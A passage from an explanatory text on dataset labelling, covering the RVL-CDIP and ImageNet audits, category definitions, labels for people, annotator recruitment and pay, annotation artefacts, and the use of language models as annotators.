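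Because the auditors wrote the criteria, the 10.5% measures departures from rules that Harley's team never saw. A cheque among the invoices, for example, is an error only under a rule written years later. If the original labels were right for all 3,253 letters that the auditors relabelled as memos, the overall rate would fall only to 9.7%. The pages that fit no category are more debatable, since broader criteria would have admitted some of them. The auditors also measured their agreement on only five categories, which did not include forms, budgets or invoices.

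Results from Jev, a commercial model not trained on RVL-CDIP, give the auditors' judgement some outside support. Jev matched the original label on 79% of the test pages whose labels the auditors accepted. Its overall score implies that it matched only about 20% of the labels they rejected or doubted. Some of those pages are hard to classify, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

### What a score of 98.8% implies

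The highest reported score on RVL-CDIP is 98.8%, by a model called LayoutLLM. If 10.5% of the labels are wrong, the model must repeat most of the mistakes to reach that score. It disagrees with the labels on only 1.2% of the pages. Even if every disagreement falls on a wrong label, the model still matches wrong labels on at least 9.3% of the pages (10.5 − 1.2), or about 89% of the wrong labels.

This calculation assumes that the test set has the same error rate as the whole benchmark. The auditors found a slightly higher rate in the test set alone, 10.8% (4,317 pages). A model that scores 98.8% misses 480 pages, so it matches at least 3,837 of the wrong labels, again 89% of them.

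Not all of those matches are mistakes by the model. On 640 of the 4,317 pages the original label is one of several valid ones, and on 2,511 no category is right. For the remaining 1,166 pages, the auditors found a better label. A model that gave the better label every time would score at most 97.1%, even if it matched the original label on every other page, and a model can score higher only by reproducing errors. By the auditors' criteria, LayoutLLM's score is therefore higher than a perfect classifier could get, and it must have chosen the wrong category on at least 686 of those 1,166 pages. The practical limit is lower than 97.1%, because reading a page correctly does not help a model match its label when no category fits. A perfect classifier that matched hardly any of those 2,511 labels would score about 91%.

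Nobody can check which pages LayoutLLM got "right", because its makers have not released the trained classifier. But Larson and Leach trained a similar model, LayoutLMv3, on the original labels. On the 1,166 pages it gave the original label 75.8% of the time and the better one 15.7% of the time. It had learned the errors from the training pages, which contain the same ones. (This also hampers software that looks for wrong labels by comparing them with a model's predictions.)

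One of the repeated errors is a placeholder that reads "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE". The phrase appears on 494 pages, 375 of which are labelled "advertisement". The auditors trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and all of them classified each of the 54 test pages with the placeholder as an advertisement. This matched the original label on 43 of those pages.

### Near-copies in the training and test sets

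A test page is a poor test of a model that was trained on a copy of it. To find copies, Larson and Leach used an image model to find the ten training pages most similar to each test page. They then compared each pair by matching small visual details and by looking for shared stretches of text, and counted it as a duplicate if both measures passed a threshold. This method found at least one duplicate or near-duplicate among the training pages for 35.2% of the test pages.

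On 1,472 pairs that the auditors had judged by hand, the method produced no false matches and found 83% of the true ones, so they call 35.2% a lower bound. But they had tuned the thresholds on those same pairs, which makes the lack of false matches slightly less impressive. The figure also depends on the definition of a near-duplicate. The auditors included copies of the same form with different entries, because a form's layout largely reveals its type. Counting only repeated scans of the same page would give a lower figure.

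The two kinds of duplicate have different causes. Larson and Leach blame repeated scanning campaigns for the cases where the same sheet of paper entered the archive more than once. Repeated forms would turn up in almost any collection of office paperwork, and they probably explain why the duplicate rate is 82.2% for product specifications and only 2.0% for file folders. Both kinds were present before Harley's team divided the pages. The validation set has nearly the same rate, 35.4%, so dividing the pages at random again would not help.

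The duplicates raise scores. Models trained on the original labels were 1.8 to 4.2 points less accurate on test pages without a detected duplicate. Those pages might have been harder, so the auditors tested image models never trained on RVL-CDIP. Their accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the trained models had benefited from training on the copies.

### Numbers stamped on the pages

The identification codes have the clearest connection to the lawsuit. During discovery, when each side hands over documents, the parties stamped a number on each page so they could refer to it later. Larson and Leach marked these codes by hand on a sample of 11,200 pages and found at least one on 92% of them.

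A classifier using only the codes labelled 69% of the test pages correctly, compared with about 6% for random guessing. Its inputs were each code's position, size and pattern of digits and letters, along with the categories of training pages with nearby numbers. Among handwritten pages, 99.9% of the codes begin with a 5. The codes probably predict a page's category because companies kept similar documents in the same files and numbered them together, but no surviving record confirms this. Duplicates also account for some of the correct classifications, since near-copies can have nearby numbers.

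That experiment shows how much information the codes contain. To measure how much of it ordinary models use, the auditors trained a program to find the codes on all 400,000 pages and painted over them in white. Image-only models that had trained on pages with codes lost 3.1 to 4.8 points on test pages without them, and models that read the text lost about two points or less. Donut, a published model that reads text directly from the image, was an exception, falling 11 points from 95.2% to 84.2%.

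The models relied on the codes mainly for pages whose labels made little sense. Painting over the codes lowered the image models' scores by 11.6 to 18.3 points on test pages that fit no category, fit several or left the auditors unsure, compared with 2.2 to 3.6 points on the rest. A page's place in the archive can still reveal its label when its content doesn't support that label. After the auditors corrected the labels and retrained the models, removing the codes lowered scores by at most 1.5 points.

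### Personal data that had no effect on scores

The archive also contains personnel files, because the companies had to disclose them. Employers once routinely used Social Security numbers to identify staff. Larson and Leach report 15,956 pages with sensitive personal data (4.0% of the benchmark), including 2,342 Social Security numbers and 12,800 dates of birth.

A team of nine found these by reading the pages. Two people checked about half of the benchmark, and one expert checked the rest alone. The auditors had tried four automatic detectors, but together these covered only four of the eleven kinds of data they wanted to find. Even for Social Security numbers, the weakest detector missed 30% of the affected documents.

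The auditors replaced each item with an invented one of the same type. On 445 resumes, this did not change any of the predictions made by the classifier they tested, so the problem would not have shown up in accuracy scores. The settlement made the documents public, but the employees and job applicants they describe were not parties to the case and never agreed to this use. The original files are still available for download.

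### Repairing the defects together

Larson and Leach retrained 13 models on corrected labels and pages without codes. They also removed duplicates and pages without exactly one settled label from the test set, which left 23,132 pages. The models scored 0.9 to 2.9 points higher on these pages than on the original benchmark. The table gives the change in points for four of the models.

| Model | Labels corrected | Codes removed | Duplicates removed | All three | Accuracy before and after |
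|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (image) | +3.5 | −0.8 | −3.5 | +0.9 | 89.3%, 90.2% |
| BERT (text) | +3.3 | −0.9 | −3.0 | +1.1 | 92.3%, 93.4% |
| LayoutLMv3 (both) | +2.7 | −0.3 | −1.8 | +1.7 | 94.8%, 96.5% |
| Linear classifier (both) | +4.0 | −0.3 | −2.5 | +2.9 | 93.1%, 96.0% |

Wrong labels had lowered the scores of these models, while duplicates and codes had raised them, so the defects partly cancelled out. A benchmark can therefore give a plausible score despite serious defects. Readers also cannot correct an old score by adding up the separate effects. For AlexNet, these add up to −0.8, but fixing the defects together changed the score by +0.9. Most of this difference arises because bad labels are more common among test pages without a duplicate (13.1%, counting doubtful labels) than among pages with one (9.4%). Removing only the duplicates leaves a test set with a larger share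 of bad labels, so label error accounts for some of the apparent drop in score.

The repaired test set is easier in one respect, since it leaves out pages with no single right answer, so the higher scores do not mean that the benchmark had underrated the models. The repair is also incomplete for three of the models, including LayoutLMv3, because their developers first trained them on IIT-CDIP, which contains the test pages with their codes.

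The retrained models also provide some evidence that wrong labels leave this benchmark's rankings mostly intact. The top nine models remain the top nine, and LayoutLMv3 stays first. But LayoutLM, an earlier version of LayoutLMv3, falls behind the much simpler linear classifier, which it had led by 0.3 points. AlexNet drops from first to last among the bottom four, which are all within a point of one another. Published differences are often this small. LayoutLMv3's reported gain over the previous version, for example, was only 0.19 points.

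The wrong labels reduced accuracy more on documents from outside the archive. Everything in RVL-CDIP predates 2006 and comes from one industry, so the auditors collected 1,002 pages from other sources, most of them recent. Training on corrected labels raised LayoutLMv3's accuracy on these pages from 83.7% to 97.2%, compared with a gain of only 2.7 points on the benchmark's own test set. Almost all of the improvement on the new pages came from better recognition of handwritten ones. The auditors labelled the new pages by their own criteria, which may favour models trained on their corrections, but they included only clear examples of each category.

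## Choosing and defining the categories

A category set is the list of labels an annotator may choose from, with their definitions. RVL-CDIP lacked a complete one. Dataset makers can settle much of the category set before labelling starts, but the most thorough relabelling of ImageNet so far suggests that the rest becomes clear only while people label.

### Decisions before the first label

The choice of categories depends on what people will do with the model's output. If the gardening forum's moderators delete insults but report threats to the police, the model needs a category for each. If they delete both, one category is enough, and annotators have one less distinction to get wrong.

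The company must also decide whether a comment may carry several labels. If annotators can pick only one of, say, ten categories, they need a rule for a comment that is both a threat and an advertisement. Letting them pick any number turns the task into ten yes-or-no questions, with 1,024 possible combinations of answers. This takes longer, but annotators don't have to discard a label that applies.

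Dataset builders also have to decide what counts as an instance of a category, such as whether a quoted insult is abuse or a toy gun is a gun. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes two such decisions. Annotators drew boxes around only the visible parts of objects, because people would disagree about where a person's hidden legs were. The team also replaced "potted plant", which annotators of an earlier benchmark had struggled to label consistently, with "flower pot". This made agreement easier but slightly changed the task, from finding plants to finding pots.

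Some examples will fit none of the categories. Annotators need a "none of these" option for them, and a separate "not sure" option for cases they can't judge. Without these options they have to guess, and in the finished file a guess looks like any other label.

### How ImageNet got its categories

ImageNet's makers took their categories from WordNet, a database of English that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began building by hand in 1985. WordNet groups nouns with the same meaning, gives each group a short definition and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, in which a coffee table is a kind of table. Russakovsky and colleagues count 21,841 groups with images, fewer than the figure of about 32,000 that the textbook cited earlier gives.

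The competition's organisers needed 1,000 categories, usually called classes. In the first year they drew them at random and removed the obscure ones by hand. They tried to prevent overlap by allowing no class to be an ancestor of another in the hierarchy. In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds, which now make up 120 of the 1,000.

A program found images by searching the web for each class's synonyms, sometimes with a word from the parent category added, and for translations into languages such as Chinese and Spanish. Crowdworkers then confirmed that the object was visible, with its WordNet definition and a link to Wikipedia to help them, but nobody asked them which of the 1,000 classes fitted best. An image's single label therefore usually came from the search that found it. One photograph labelled "computer mouse" also shows objects from at least 11 other classes, including a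 printer and a desk.

The makers checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five errors, or 0.3%. Later checks of images from the same pool have found far more. The makers probably shared the crowdworkers' loose idea of what each class meant, so their check could confirm that the process had worked as designed but did not test the definitions.

### Construct validity

A category has construct validity if it measures the concept it names. A team can apply a category consistently and still measure something else.

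Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, give several examples. Every image labelled "canoe" in the validation set, the 50,000 images on which researchers usually report scores, shows a kayak. A high score on that class therefore reflects skill at recognising kayaks, for which ImageNet has no class. In the paper's tests, OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to written names, recognised 48% of these images when given the name "canoe" and all of them when given "kayak".

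WordNet defines a "sunglass" as a lens for starting fires with the sun's rays, but ImageNet's "sunglass" class contains pictures of sunglasses, which already have their own class. The "tiger cat" class should contain striped domestic cats, but it also contains small South American wild cats and many tigers. OpenCLIP classified nearly a quarter of the class's training images as tigers.

Spotting some labelling mistakes requires an expert. An animal specialist relabelled four classes from the weasel family and accepted 68% of the labels for mink, 44% for weasels, 32% for polecats and 2% for black-footed ferrets. Most of the supposed black-footed ferrets were domestic ferrets, which have no class of their own in the dataset.

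The rule that no class could be an ancestor of another did not prevent overlap either, because it covered only the relations recorded in WordNet. "Tusker" and "African elephant" are both classes, as are "laptop" and "notebook". Kisel and colleagues identified 151 classes with problems of this kind. OpenCLIP scored 73.5% on them in the validation set, compared with 86.6% on the rest. Part of that gap comes from the method, because the researchers looked for problems among classes that another model often misclassified.

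Such ambiguities also limit what relabelling can achieve. Labels from earlier studies matched for only about 58% of the validation images that more than one study had checked. The studies used different interpretations of the classes.

### ReImageNet

The same group, at the Czech Technical University in Prague, then relabelled the whole validation set. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes the result, ReImageNet. Seven annotators, aged 16 to 50 and trained in-house, did the work, and one of them led throughout. They practised on deliberately difficult classes and moved on to real ones only after the researchers had approved their work.

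Nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind, so the team divided them into 97 groups, mostly of classes with the same parent in WordNet. The median group had seven classes and the largest, birds, had 59. Annotators looked through the images in a group before labelling any of them. They consulted references such as the wildlife site iNaturalist, wrote a working definition of each class in a shared table and settled doubtful cases with the researchers in a group chat. This reversed the original procedure, in which workers started with a word and checked images against it.

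Annotators then drew a box around each object and labelled it, with suggestions from two models on screen. They had rules for classes that overlap:

| Relation between classes | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| One is a kind of the other | Agaric, mushroom | Choose the narrower class; software adds the broader one |
| One is part of the other | Space bar, keyboard | Label both if both are present |
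| Near-synonyms | Laptop, notebook | Choose either; scoring accepts both |
| Both describe one object | Cardigan, wool | Give the object both labels |

The team found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. This figure appears to include the 1,886 images (3.8%) that contain no object from any class. Another 4,150 images contain an object from one of the classes, but the original label names a different class.

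A third of the images (33.3%) have several valid labels. Four earlier relabelling efforts had put that share between 11.0% and 21.6%. The new figure is higher partly because Volkov and colleagues at first asked for every visible object, so it depends on their labelling rule as well as on the photographs.

The 12% also depends on how the team handled classes whose names did not match their images. The team preferred renaming the class to discarding the images. This keeps the benchmark usable, but it also makes some labels correct that were wrong by WordNet's definition.

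### What the new labels did to model scores

The team scored ten models on the 48,114 images with at least one valid label, first against the original labels and then against its own labels. The last column covers the 2,763 images that have exactly one valid label and whose original label was wrong.

| Model | Original labels | New labels | Change | Accuracy where the original was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
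| GPT-5.4 | 72.54% | 77.64% | +5.10 | 46.11% |
| Qwen3-VL | 70.95% | 77.04% | +6.09 | 45.71% |
| SigLIP2-g | 86.74% | 88.99% | +2.25 | 42.60% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.07% | 88.23% | +1.16 | 36.74% |
| EVA-02 | 91.33% | 91.38% | +0.05 | 35.58% |

GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL are language models that also accept images. They gave free-text answers, and a program matched each answer to the nearest class name. SigLIP2-g was trained on captioned images, while EfficientNetV2 and EVA-02 were trained on ImageNet's labels.

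Some of the improvement comes from more lenient scoring, since a model now gets credit for naming any valid object in the picture. This makes the new scores hard to compare with a decade of published ones. But lenient scoring doesn't explain the last column, where the models trained on ImageNet's labels do worst, probably because they learned the mistakes in those labels. EVA-02 matched the original label on about 43,940 images. On images where that label was valid, it gave a valid answer only about 42,570 times, so at least 1,370 of its matches were with wrong labels, or about a third of the 4,150 images where the original label named the wrong class.

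EVA-02 stays first under both sets of labels, but SigLIP2-g overtakes EfficientNetV2. The team also ran a stricter comparison on 38,628 image crops, each containing exactly one labelled object. SigLIP2-g scored 78.87% and EVA-02 77.81%. Models trained on whole photographs may be at a disadvantage on these crops. Still, the best model depends partly on whether the task is to name something in a photograph or to name a particular object.

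Scores also depend on how a benchmark treats images that fit none of its categories. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same group, covered 625 classes and counted every answer as correct on the 4.3% of images with no valid label. This could add up to 4.3 points to a model's score. ReImageNet leaves such images out, so the gains in the two papers aren't directly comparable.

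### Why the definitions kept changing

Volkov and colleagues expected their earlier study of ImageNet's faults to give them reliable guidelines, but questions in the group chat and test batches that several annotators unknowingly labelled kept revealing unforeseen cases. The rule to label every visible object failed because some objects were only a few dozen pixels wide, and people could recognise them only by zooming in and guessing from the surroundings. The team changed the rule to cover objects that stand out on first viewing, and added tags for toys and drawings, for reflections, and for groups of five or more similar objects.

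They conclude that nobody can finish the definitions before annotation begins, because many problems appear only when someone has to label a particular image. Each change to a definition also leaves earlier images labelled under an old rule, so the team is now going through the set a second time.

The argument is convincing for ImageNet, where the team inherited 1,000 names that often did not suit the pictures. People who write their own categories for a narrower purpose may be able to settle more of the definitions in advance. The project had no comparison group that fixed its definitions after a short trial, so it is unclear how much the later revisions improved the labels.

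Volkov and colleagues admit several other limits. All the annotators have a European background, which may affect how they understand a class such as "abaya", and none is an expert in telling similar species apart. A mistake in the shared table affects every image in the class. The models' suggestions may have influenced the annotators, but they also helped to find real mistakes. In a trial on disputed images, annotators adopted or added GPT-4o's answer in about half the cases. The new definitions are based on validation images and may not suit the training set, which does contain canoes. Relabelling also doesn't address where the images came from or whether some of the categories should exist.

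### Categories of people

That last question is most serious when the categories describe people. Only three of the competition's 1,000 classes do: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. The full ImageNet had 2,832 categories of people.

In *Excavating AI*, Crawford and Paglen (2019) found that ImageNet's categories for people included "debtor", "snob" and "kleptomaniac", along with racist and sexual slurs. A photograph of a young woman lying on a beach towel was labelled "kleptomaniac". Crawford and Paglen argue that such a label assumes that the concept is stable, has a visible form and fits the person in the picture. They conclude that there is no neutral way to label people, and that deleting offensive words or balancing the images by skin tone will not provide one.

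The objection about visibility concerns construct validity. It is decisive for "debtor" but has much less force for "scuba diver", since the equipment is in the picture. Michael Lyons, who co-created a dataset of facial expressions that the essay criticises, argues in *Excavating “Excavating AI”* (2020) that the essay puts collections with different purposes, terms of use and consent arrangements under the single heading of "training sets". Lyons has an interest in the dispute, but the point is fair, because a label's validity depends on what people use it for.

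ImageNet's maintainers had begun their own review in September 2018, a year before the essay. In *Towards Fairer Datasets*, Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) asked 12 graduate students to flag categories that were offensive or could cause offence when misapplied, such as those for religion or sexual orientation. The students flagged 1,593. Crowdworkers then rated the remaining 1,239 from 1 to 5 on how easily each brought an image to mind, and only 158 averaged at least 4.

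The rating also has validity problems. Yang and colleagues wanted to know whether a photograph can show that someone belongs to a category, but they asked raters how easy the category was to imagine. "Daughter" scored 5.0, the maximum, although nothing visible distinguishes daughters from other women and girls. "Cotter", which means a Scottish peasant, scored 1.70, compared with 3.36 for "peasant", probably because few raters knew the word.

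A model's accuracy is also a poor test of a category's validity. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier on 143 of the categories, and it was 89% accurate on "ancient", defined as a person who lived in ancient times. Many of the images in that category showed ancient artefacts, which are easy to distinguish from photographs of people.

The maintainers removed about 2,700 person categories from the official ImageNet download (ImageNet, 2021). Crawford and Paglen had welcomed the plan as a first step but doubted that technical fixes would resolve the deeper issues (The Art Newspaper, 2019). Removal had little effect on existing copies. Luccioni and Crawford looked at 65 published models trained on some version of ImageNet and found one that used the filtered version and 24 that used the withdrawn one.

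### Race and gender labels in face datasets

UTKFace labels each of its more than 20,000 face images with one of two genders and one of five races: White, Black, Asian, Indian or "Others". IBM's Diversity in Faces added measurements of the skull and face to almost a million images from the photo site Flickr. Three crowdworkers per image provided its subjective labels of age and gender. Crawford and Paglen object that a photograph can't establish gender identity, that UTKFace's racial classes resemble those of apartheid South Africa, and that nobody asked the people shown. They add that more varied data may simply make surveillance more effective.

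The case for demographic labels is that unequal performance can't be detected without them. Suppose a face recognition system is right for 97% of 900 light-skinned people and 77% of 100 dark-skinned people. Its overall accuracy is 95%, which looks fine. Yang and colleagues note that researchers have found large differences in error rates between racial groups in real systems, and argue that studying such bias requires demographic labels on images.

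One research team labelled each person's gender as male, female or unsure, and used three bands for skin colour and four for age. The gender label records how a person looks to others, which may not match the person's identity. The team reasoned that imperfect individual labels can still give an approximate breakdown of a group. This holds if the mistakes roughly cancel out, but not if annotators consistently misjudge one group.

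They also decided not to publish the individual labels. Instead, they planned a tool that would return a balanced selection of images, with safeguards against inferring anyone's label from the selection. This addresses the objection about exposing individuals, but not the one about consent.

Whether a label is suitable depends on the inequality in question. If the concern is that a camera may fail on dark skin, skin colour is close to the relevant property, and an observer can judge it. If the concern is how a system treats people of a particular ethnic identity, observers can only guess that identity, and the people themselves are a better source. Labels can also mislead researchers who rely on them. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, found that many studies of fairness in lending used the "sex" column of a popular dataset, German Credit, although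 existing documentation showed that nobody can reliably recover sex from it.

### Writing and revising definitions

A team can start by drafting a page for each category. The page should state the category's purpose and definition, give examples just inside and just outside its boundary, and explain how to label examples that also fit another category. For categories of people, it should also state what evidence an annotator may use and why the dataset needs the label.

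The team should then test the draft on hard cases, because easy ones make almost any definition look adequate. The forum company could collect quoted insults, jokes between friends and comments that moderators had argued over. Several people should label the same comments separately, with "none of these" and "not sure" as options. Where their labels differ, the team can ask whether someone made a mistake or the definition allows both answers.

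Labelling will bring up more cases that require changes to the category definitions. Each change needs a log entry with the date, the old and new wording, the reason and the example that prompted it. *Social Inclusion in Curated Contexts* (Huang and Liem, 2022) describes a portrait that Amsterdam's Rijksmuseum catalogued in 1922 as an "East Indian type". The portrait later had a racist title and then a neutral one, before research in the painter's family archives revealed the girl's name, Isabella. Old wording is worth keeping because someone using an old catalogue entry needs to know which wording was in force.

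Finally, when the team changes a category, it has to recheck some of the labels it has already assigned, and how many depends on whether the change narrows or widens the category. Suppose the forum company has labelled 4,000 comments, 440 of them abusive, when it decides that quoting an insult in order to complain about it is not abuse. This narrows the category, so the company has to recheck only the 440. If it decides instead that condescension is abuse, it has to recheck the other 3,560. The team should therefore spend most of a pilot looking for what a category might be leaving out.

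## Who applies the labels and under what instructions

Once the forum company has defined "abusive", somebody has to read 10,000 comments and apply the definition. The labels will depend partly on who the company chooses, how it pays them, and what it tells them and shows them on screen.

### Crowd workers, staff, experts or models

| Annotators | Reasons to choose them | Signs of a bad choice |
|---|---|---|
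| Crowd workers | Quick, cheap and numerous | Hasty answers; a few people doing most of the work |
| Trained staff | Can learn long guidelines and ask questions | Consistent labels that all share one misreading |
| Domain experts | Notice distinctions that others miss | So few labels that one expert's habits stand out |
| Models | Very cheap, and available for millions of examples | Errors that follow a pattern and so don't cancel out |

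Most crowd workers could sort the forum's comments, although someone who has never gardened may mistake "deadhead the lot of them" for a threat. If a task needs more knowledge than the annotators have, they can mislabel a whole class, as when ImageNet's workers accepted domestic ferrets as black-footed ferrets.

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) have come to rely less on crowd workers for annotation. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 human annotation tasks from 1,603 NLP papers. Crowd workers did 46.7% of the tasks in papers from 2018 to 2021 and 25.0% in those from 2022 to 2025. The share done by other named groups, such as students, experts and hired assistants, rose from 32.2% to 53.1%. The share of tasks that needed no special knowledge fell from 58.5% to 32.2%.

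On subjective tasks, careful people can give different labels because of who they are or what they believe. Pei and Jurgens (2023) found that annotators' demographic backgrounds influenced how offensive they judged comments to be. Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which annotators' social and political attitudes affected their labels for sexism and misogyny. Researchers can't assign people a background at random, so they can't isolate its effect from everything that goes with it. This hardly matters to a dataset maker, because recruiting a different group would change the labels whatever the exact cause.

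### Recruitment and pay

Payment per item rewards speed. Suppose the forum company pays five cents a comment. A worker who takes 30 seconds over each one earns $6 an hour, and one who takes ten seconds earns $18. Hasty work tends to produce very short completion times, long runs of the same answer and overuse of the first option. Hourly pay removes this incentive, but the company then has to set a reasonable pace.

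Neither a salary nor piecework guarantees decent pay. In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) describe two annotation companies they visited in 2019. One, in Buenos Aires, paid its staff a regular salary at the legal minimum of $1.70 an hour, which left them well below the poverty line. The other, in Sofia, paid freelancers by the picture or sometimes by the annotation. Most were satisfied with the rates but wanted steadier work. Several annotators, mainly in Sofia, said deadlines were often hard to meet.

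### Interpretations that clients fix in advance

Miceli and colleagues studied who decides what an image means. They observed annotation projects at two companies and held 24 interviews, including some with managers at other companies and engineers who use labelled data. In most cases, the client had decided what the images meant before any annotator saw them.

One client in Sofia wanted labelled faces for a recognition system on mobile phones. Its emailed instructions listed seven ethnicities, including "Caucasian", "Japanese" and "Latino", with no option for anyone else. The age groups overlapped at 2, 16 and 65. The annotator who managed the project misremembered one of the age limits, but he called the task easy and said nobody had asked him a question about it. When annotators were unsure, their company asked the client and usually did as the client said.

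Annotators in Buenos Aires had more freedom on a trial project, where they counted the vehicles entering a petrol station and chose the categories themselves. They still tried to guess what the client would value. To save time, each person counted one type of vehicle, which left nobody to check the counts, and the client would not have paid for a second count.

Central control can be reasonable, because a forum has to apply the same rules to all its members, and annotators at both companies said clear instructions made their work easier. But annotators' objections may never reach the person who wrote the rule. A comment box and a "none of these" option are easy ways to collect them.

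Miceli and colleagues chose companies that hire from poor and vulnerable groups, partly because they expected the lines of authority there to be easy to trace. Many of the annotators in Sofia also had limited English, so the answer "it's easy" may not have expressed everything they thought. The study gives a convincing account of how clients control labels, but it has no comparison to show how much that control changed the labels.

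### Examples that workers copy

For many language datasets, workers write the examples as well as label them, and their writing habits can reveal the correct label. Researchers call such a pattern an annotation artefact.

The best-known case is natural language inference, which means deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. To build the SNLI dataset, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. Given "A woman is planting roses by a wall", a worker in a hurry might write "A person is outdoors" for the true sentence and "Nobody is outside" for the false one. For *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the second sentences alone. It chose the right label for about 67%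 of the examples in SNLI and 53% of those in MultiNLI, a similar dataset. Guessing would get about a third right in either. Vague words such as "outdoors" suggested a true sentence, and negatives such as "nobody" suggested a false one.

A score of 67% is therefore no evidence that a model can compare the two sentences, though this doesn't prove that a model given both ignores the first.

Some of these habits may start with the instructions. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 benchmarks for which crowd workers had written questions or other text after seeing a few examples, 8.4 on average. They identified the most common word pattern in each set of examples, then searched for it in the finished data. It appeared in about 73% of the examples and 61% of the data. In one part of MC-TACO, a benchmark about time, every example asked "how long", and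 so did 87.6% of the questions that workers wrote, although there are other ways to ask about an event's duration.

The 61% overstates the problem. In several benchmarks the pattern is just "what" followed by a verb such as "is" or "did", which would be common in any set of questions. Parmar and colleagues ran a better test on two of the benchmarks by collecting data without showing annotators examples, and the patterns became much less frequent.

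The effect on scores was modest. Small models trained on the full data averaged 56.4 points on test questions with the pattern and 52.4 on the others, and the gap was narrower for larger models. The effect was larger when models were trained only on questions with the pattern. On DROP, a benchmark of numerical questions, one such model scored 75.7 on questions with the pattern and 31.8 on the rest. The same model scored 76.0 and 78.9 when trained on all the questions.

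Showing workers more examples may not solve the problem, since they amplified the pattern in some benchmarks that had relatively many examples. Parmar and colleagues suggest showing each worker a different random few from a varied and growing pool, and checking the wording during collection.

Since the discovery about SNLI, testing a model on half the input has become a common check on new datasets. Some researchers remove the examples such a model gets right, though this leaves any artefact the model failed to learn. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) instead asked workers to edit existing texts just enough to change the label. This makes most of the wording useless as a clue, because nearly the same words appear under both labels.

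### The screen, the pilot and later checks

The screen limits what annotators can express. In another of the Sofia projects, annotators had to pick the damaged car part from a menu in the client's software. Information shown beside an example can also affect how they label it. In an experiment by Sap and colleagues (2019), crowd workers were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the screen told them that its author was probably writing in African American English. The forum company could run a similar test by showing half its annotators the whole thread and comparing their labels with the others'. It could also shuffle the order of the options to see whether annotators choose the first one more often.

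A pilot round shows why annotators disagree, which determines how to combine their answers. For *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021), students labelled 200 research papers by answering up to 15 questions about each. They had trained for four weeks and practised on 40 other papers, but they all gave the same first answer only 48% of the time, averaged across the questions. Usually they disagreed because some had found a detail that the others had missed, not because they had interpreted a passage differently. A majority vote would discard the correct answer whenever only one or two people had found it, so the team discussed each disagreement instead.

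Without a pilot, a confusing instruction affects the whole dataset, but even a good pilot doesn't ensure that annotators will still be careful in the tenth week. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Geiger, Yu and colleagues, 2019) lists ways to catch careless crowd workers, including mixing in items with known answers and showing people the same item twice to see whether they agree with themselves. Known answers suit factual tasks better than subjective ones, where they may only remove people who disagree with the dataset's maker.

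Someone should also keep looking at the examples themselves, as several of the 18 dataset creators interviewed for *Building Better Datasets* (Orr and Crawford, 2024) recommended. The makers of WorldStrat, a collection of satellite images, noticed black bars in some of their pictures and traced them to a mismatch between coordinate systems, a problem that no check on the annotators would have found.

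### Models as annotators

The NLP audit also tested a model as an annotator. Researchers filled in a form with 26 fields for each annotation task in 41 papers and then settled their disagreements. Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the settled answers 79.9% of the time, while pairs of researchers had matched each other 79.2% of the time. That comparison slightly favours the model, because settled answers contain fewer slips than one person's first attempt. The model matched the researchers' original answers 74.8% of the time.

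Overall, the model was about as good as another researcher, but results varied by field. It did better on whether a paper's authors had filtered out bad annotations (85.9% against 66.2%) and worse on where they had found their annotators (59.4% against 66.2%). It was also far cheaper, at about €4 per paper (€8,300 for 1,995 papers) against roughly €100 for the human work (about €6,300 for 61 papers, including second readings and discussion).

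High agreement can still lead to wrong conclusions if the model's errors follow a pattern. Suppose a model labels dry humour as abuse, and the forum's older members use dry humour more often. The company might conclude that older members are more abusive even if the model labels 95% of comments correctly.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens. They had 18 models each do 37 annotation tasks from social science, such as classifying the political position of manifesto sentences, with at least five different prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about whether a label was more common in one group of texts than in another, once with the human labels and once with each set of model labels.

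When the human labels showed no significant difference, labels from GPT-4o, one of the best models tested, showed a significant difference 26% of the time. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and showed the opposite difference another 4% of the time. With the two kinds of hypothesis weighted equally, labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and labels from the smallest about 50%. On one task, a model was 93% accurate, but its labels still led to wrong conclusions on half the hypotheses.

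Researchers can often get the result they want through their choice of model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. Some false positives are inevitable with around a hundred combinations, but the figure was still about 70% with only the seven best models.

I would not read the 31% as the gap between models and people, because a second human team would also have changed some conclusions, particularly those near the significance threshold. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and they had to answer in at most 20 tokens (short pieces of text), which left little room for reasoning. Larger models made fewer errors in the study, so current ones probably do better. But any annotator whose errors are systematic can be accurate on single examples and still get a comparison between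 groups wrong.

Human labels remain useful as a check. When Baumann and colleagues used only 100 human labels and no model labels, about 10% of the hypotheses with no real difference came out as significant, compared with 30–40% when they combined human labels with uncorrected model labels. But 100 labels are too few to detect many real differences. Statistical corrections that combine both kinds of label also reduce false alarms, but they can raise the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points. Whatever the method, researchers should settle on the model and prompt before they see the results, and report every combination they tried.

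### Model answers inside human labels

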